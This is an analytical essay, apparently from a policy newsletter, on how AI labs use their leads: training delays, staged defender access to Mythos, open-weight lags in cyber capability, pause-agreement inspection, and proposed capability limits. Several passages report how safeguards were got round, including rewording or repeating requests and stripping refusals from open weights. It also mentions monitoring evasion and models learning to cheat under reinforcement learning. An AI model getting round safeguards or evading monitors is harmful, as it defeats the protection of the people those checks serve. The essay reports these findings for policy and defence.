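Anthropic is now doing that too. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving models to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other staff are joining them. The company has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated machines. Smaller experiments continue and will make up some of the lost time.

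Six weeks is evidently long enough for a lot of security work. It is harder to say how much a lab can learn in that time about whether its model has the right aims. Amodei has said the delay will continue if he isn't satisfied by January.

A lab also gives up more by delaying than it used to. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports that the evaluation group METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. At the old frontier rate of about three weeks per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a lab that delayed six weeks gave up two points; at twice that rate, it gives up four. Safety researchers also have to deal with a bigger jump in ability in the same number of weeks.

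Some people doubt that these delays are much of a sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that the products due this autumn came out on schedule. It accepts that something was delayed, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* says that a shortage of computing power probably also influenced the decision to restrict Mythos.

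A delay is no less useful when the motives for it are mixed, but the next one is harder to count on. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists a complaint by Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't show that the risks are under control. Whether Anthropic uses its lead to slow down is now largely up to its managers' judgement at the time, and since November they have had to answer to public shareholders.

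Rivals can benefit from a lab's pre-release testing without speeding up their own work. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Chinese labs keep improving their models while American labs test theirs before release, and calls this probably the biggest reason the Chinese labs stay near the frontier. That may overstate the effect, since some of the gain is only relative to the models on sale. But the delay still matters commercially, because a lab that spends three months testing a new model may face a cheaper competitor on the day it releases it.

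### Giving defenders a head start

A lab can also use its lead to help other people prepare. Under staged access, it gives a dangerous capability first to those who can defend against it, and to everyone else later or with restrictions. Anthropic did this in April with Project Glasswing, which let cybersecurity firms and selected partners use Mythos to find and fix flaws in important software. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos* that Mythos was the first model since GPT-2 in 2019 that its developer initially withheld from the public entirely.

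Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to Mythos. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the better model and big improvements in Mozilla's own techniques for directing models and filtering out false leads. A small software project with early access but no security engineers would have got much less out of the model.

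Such a head start lasts until attackers can get a similar model without safeguards, usually an open-weight one. On 16 October Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. That lag is longer than Epoch AI's four-month average for general ability.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a slightly shorter lag for earlier models. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. The overall lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare. It also warned that its results didn't show whether open-weight models would soon repeat the large jump Mythos Preview and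 GPT-5.5 made in April.

Anthropic said in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at developing working attacks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to release the weights two weeks later. If Anthropic is right, Glasswing's partners, who got Mythos on 7 April, had it for a little under five months before anyone could download a model close to it. Anthropic's own staff had been using Mythos for six weeks before the partners got it, so the partners could have had more time if Anthropic had brought them in earlier.

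Five months is plenty of time to get a fix to Firefox users. For the patches examined in Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, the median time from writing a fix to releasing it was 19 days, and browsers mostly update themselves. Companies often take many weeks or months to install fixes on their own systems, because they have to check that nothing else breaks. A hospital with old equipment could easily take the whole five months. jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that the defenders' head start is running out and that getting fixes installed is now the hard part.

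Publishing a fix can also end the head start for that bug, because it shows attackers where to look. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 a release. The delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users therefore matters as much as one lab's lead over another, and software makers can shorten that delay themselves.

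Over a longer period, finding bugs cheaply should still favour defenders. Attackers used to spend months looking for one flaw in a program that its owner could not afford to search completely. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* explains that such a flaw is worth less to an attacker once the owner can search the whole program. This applies best to software that its owner still maintains.

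Followers have begun to use staged access too. Z.ai gave selected security partners GLM-5.3 in controlled conditions during the two weeks before it planned to release the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is shorter than Firefox's median of 19 days, so even a fast-moving project would have struggled to find a bug and ship a fix in time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their most capable models for hacking. A developer can't enforce registration once the weights are public.

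### Preparing before a capability spreads

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained why this situation keeps recurring in a 2023 paper, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. As training becomes more efficient, more developers can afford to reach a given level of ability, which they call the access effect. At the same time, developers who could already afford that level can reach a higher one with the same spending, which they call the performance effect.

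Suppose a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train today, and shared progress makes training 3.4 times as efficient each year, roughly the rate implied by Mertens and colleagues' data. The same capability costs $29 million after one year and less than $9 million after two. A lab that still spends $100 million after one year gets a model that would cost $340 million to train today.

The biggest spenders will therefore usually find a new dangerous capability first, and they can be fairly sure that others will have it later. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that these labs should test for such capabilities and share what they learn, and that governments should build defences before the capabilities become cheap. The leader's stronger model may help by finding bugs that attackers could later exploit with a weaker one. It helps less where defence needs factories, stockpiles or trained people.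 For example, if a model identifies a biological threat six months early, people still have to produce a vaccine.

### Whether safeguards survive copying

Anthropic claims that models built by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American companies put on theirs. It gave no test results, but there are good reasons to expect this. Some of a closed model's safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, and distillation doesn't copy them. The student model could learn to refuse from the teacher's refusals, but someone collecting useful answers has good reason to discard the refusals.

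Direct tests show that GLM-5.2 has weak safeguards. CAISI gave it 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical attack-development tasks without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models in the test.

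The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test on it. These hacking results are compatible with the earlier ones if GLM-5.2's refusals depend mostly on how a request is worded.

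Neither evaluation shows whether distillation caused the weakness. Z.ai may have put less work into safety training. To find out, someone would have to train the same base model with and without a teacher's answers, then compare how often each version refused.

For an open-weight model, the answer makes little practical difference. People with the weights can remove a model's tendency to refuse, and AISI says this is often easy. They can also run the model where no one monitors it or bans abusers. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes declined AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Far.ai, a research organisation, also found hundreds of general-purpose ways round the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The owners of closed models can fix such weaknesses for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can't fix copies that people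 have already downloaded.

A follower that keeps its copy of a model closed could add strong safeguards. Even a careful lab that trained its model from scratch would lose control of its safeguards if it published the weights. Measures against distillation may slow a capability's spread, but they don't strengthen the safeguards on models whose weights are already public.

### What happens if the leader stops

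A leader that stops altogether stays ahead for longer than the length of its lead, because spillover to the follower fades as the gap closes. In Gan's main scenario, a country six months ahead could pause alone for up to 12 months before the follower caught up.

If both countries pause, neither loses ground, but each may be tempted to carry on in secret. Gan asks how long an agreement could hold under these conditions. Both sides keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that cheats later catches up faster. A country that starts cheating in the twelfth month reaches the leader's level in 8.6 months. Inspectors who need ten months to detect cheating would therefore be too late, although they would have been in time if it had begun at the start of the pause.

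Gan gives each outcome an illustrative value to a country: 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. A country gains nothing on average by cheating if its chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5). The shorter the catch-up time, the faster inspectors must work to keep the chance that high. Faster inspection costs more, and no country will spend more on inspection than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's costs, the fastest monitoring worth buying would take 18 months on average to detect cheating.

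| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Slowest average detection time that still deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

The required detection time falls below 18 months at month 18.9, between the second and third rows, when the catch-up time reaches 6.9 months. From then on, the agreement no longer holds on these assumptions. It could last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never have signed if monitoring cost twice as much.

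The date is only an illustration, because Gan had no evidence for some of the values behind it and separately assumed how much time the follower would have to respond if the leader cheated. Even at the point where cheating stops being worthwhile, an attempt would succeed 68 percent of the time, which few defence ministries would accept. But a follower that briefly overtook a paused leader in this scenario would not reach the most advanced level of AI first, so cheating is worth much less than Gan assumes unless a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

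More generally, it seems right that an agreement gets harder to keep as computing power grows, and that evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The agreement needs 6.9 months, so on the same figures it would fail from the first day. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are much closer to having equal compute than Chinese and American labs are.

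### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. One weakness of acting alone is that a careful lab loses ground to a careless one. Shared limits would prevent this if both labs kept to them.

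Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI did not say in its essay where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Amodei, who published his own proposals a few hours earlier, wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block a dangerous model, and would require labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait.

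OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. Pachocki had suggested this a week earlier, saying that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). One advantage is that labs already track perplexity, but Pachocki concedes that it is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

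Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but pointed out that pre-training loss, which is perplexity in another form, does not measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the comparison for four OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

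| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also thinks labs could manipulate the measure, and that limiting only pre-training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed task can teach a model to cheat to raise its score. Kaplan would combine several checks, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the labs.

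These figures are a strong objection to using loss alone, though OpenAI had proposed combining it with other measurements. Copying by rivals makes the problem worse, because a lab held at the pre-training limit would still be competing on post-training, where methods are easiest to copy and rivals catch up fastest. Any common limit also stops the leader first, while labs behind it can continue until they reach the limit and a lab outside the agreement can go past it.

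### The case against relying on a lead

Every lab can say that it needs to be ahead to be careful, and if they all act on this, they race. Mowshowitz raises this objection to Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that its pursuit of superintelligence leads others to pursue it too. Amodei replies that good practices spread, because other companies copy them when they lose recruits to Anthropic. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but points out that a lab can set such an example from second place.

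Glasswing needed a model that attackers didn't yet have, so the lab behind it had to be in the lead. That is a reason to want a leading lab that will share its model with defenders, but it doesn't show that the lead must be long or that racing to extend it makes anyone safer.

A long lead also gives one company a lot of power. In April, Mowshowitz observed that Anthropic could in theory have used Mythos's discoveries against almost any software in the world, and praised it for refusing to. People outside the company had to rely on that refusal. When several labs have similar models within months, none of them holds such an advantage for long. OpenAI makes a similar argument, that commercial competition limits the concentration of power. The argument serves OpenAI's interests, but it isn't obviously wrong.

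Fast diffusion also helps outsiders study models. AISI worries about open weights in cybersecurity, but it also uses them for safety research that it couldn't do through an API. When Anthropic restricted Mythos, outside researchers had to take many of the company's claims on trust. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complained that Anthropic had published no false-positive rate for the model's bug-finding and no comparison with established tools.

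Open models can also help defenders whom no lab has chosen as partners. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, because hospitals can't adapt within a week the way ransomware gangs can. He is probably right about hospitals in the first few months after a release, when a lead is most useful. A year later, they may well be safer because they have had cheap access to the same tools.

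Withholding a model entirely removes a check on the leading lab's power and prevents outside scrutiny. Anthropic avoided some of this loss by selling Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Outsiders could use most of Mythos 5's capabilities, but Anthropic still decided who could examine the rest.
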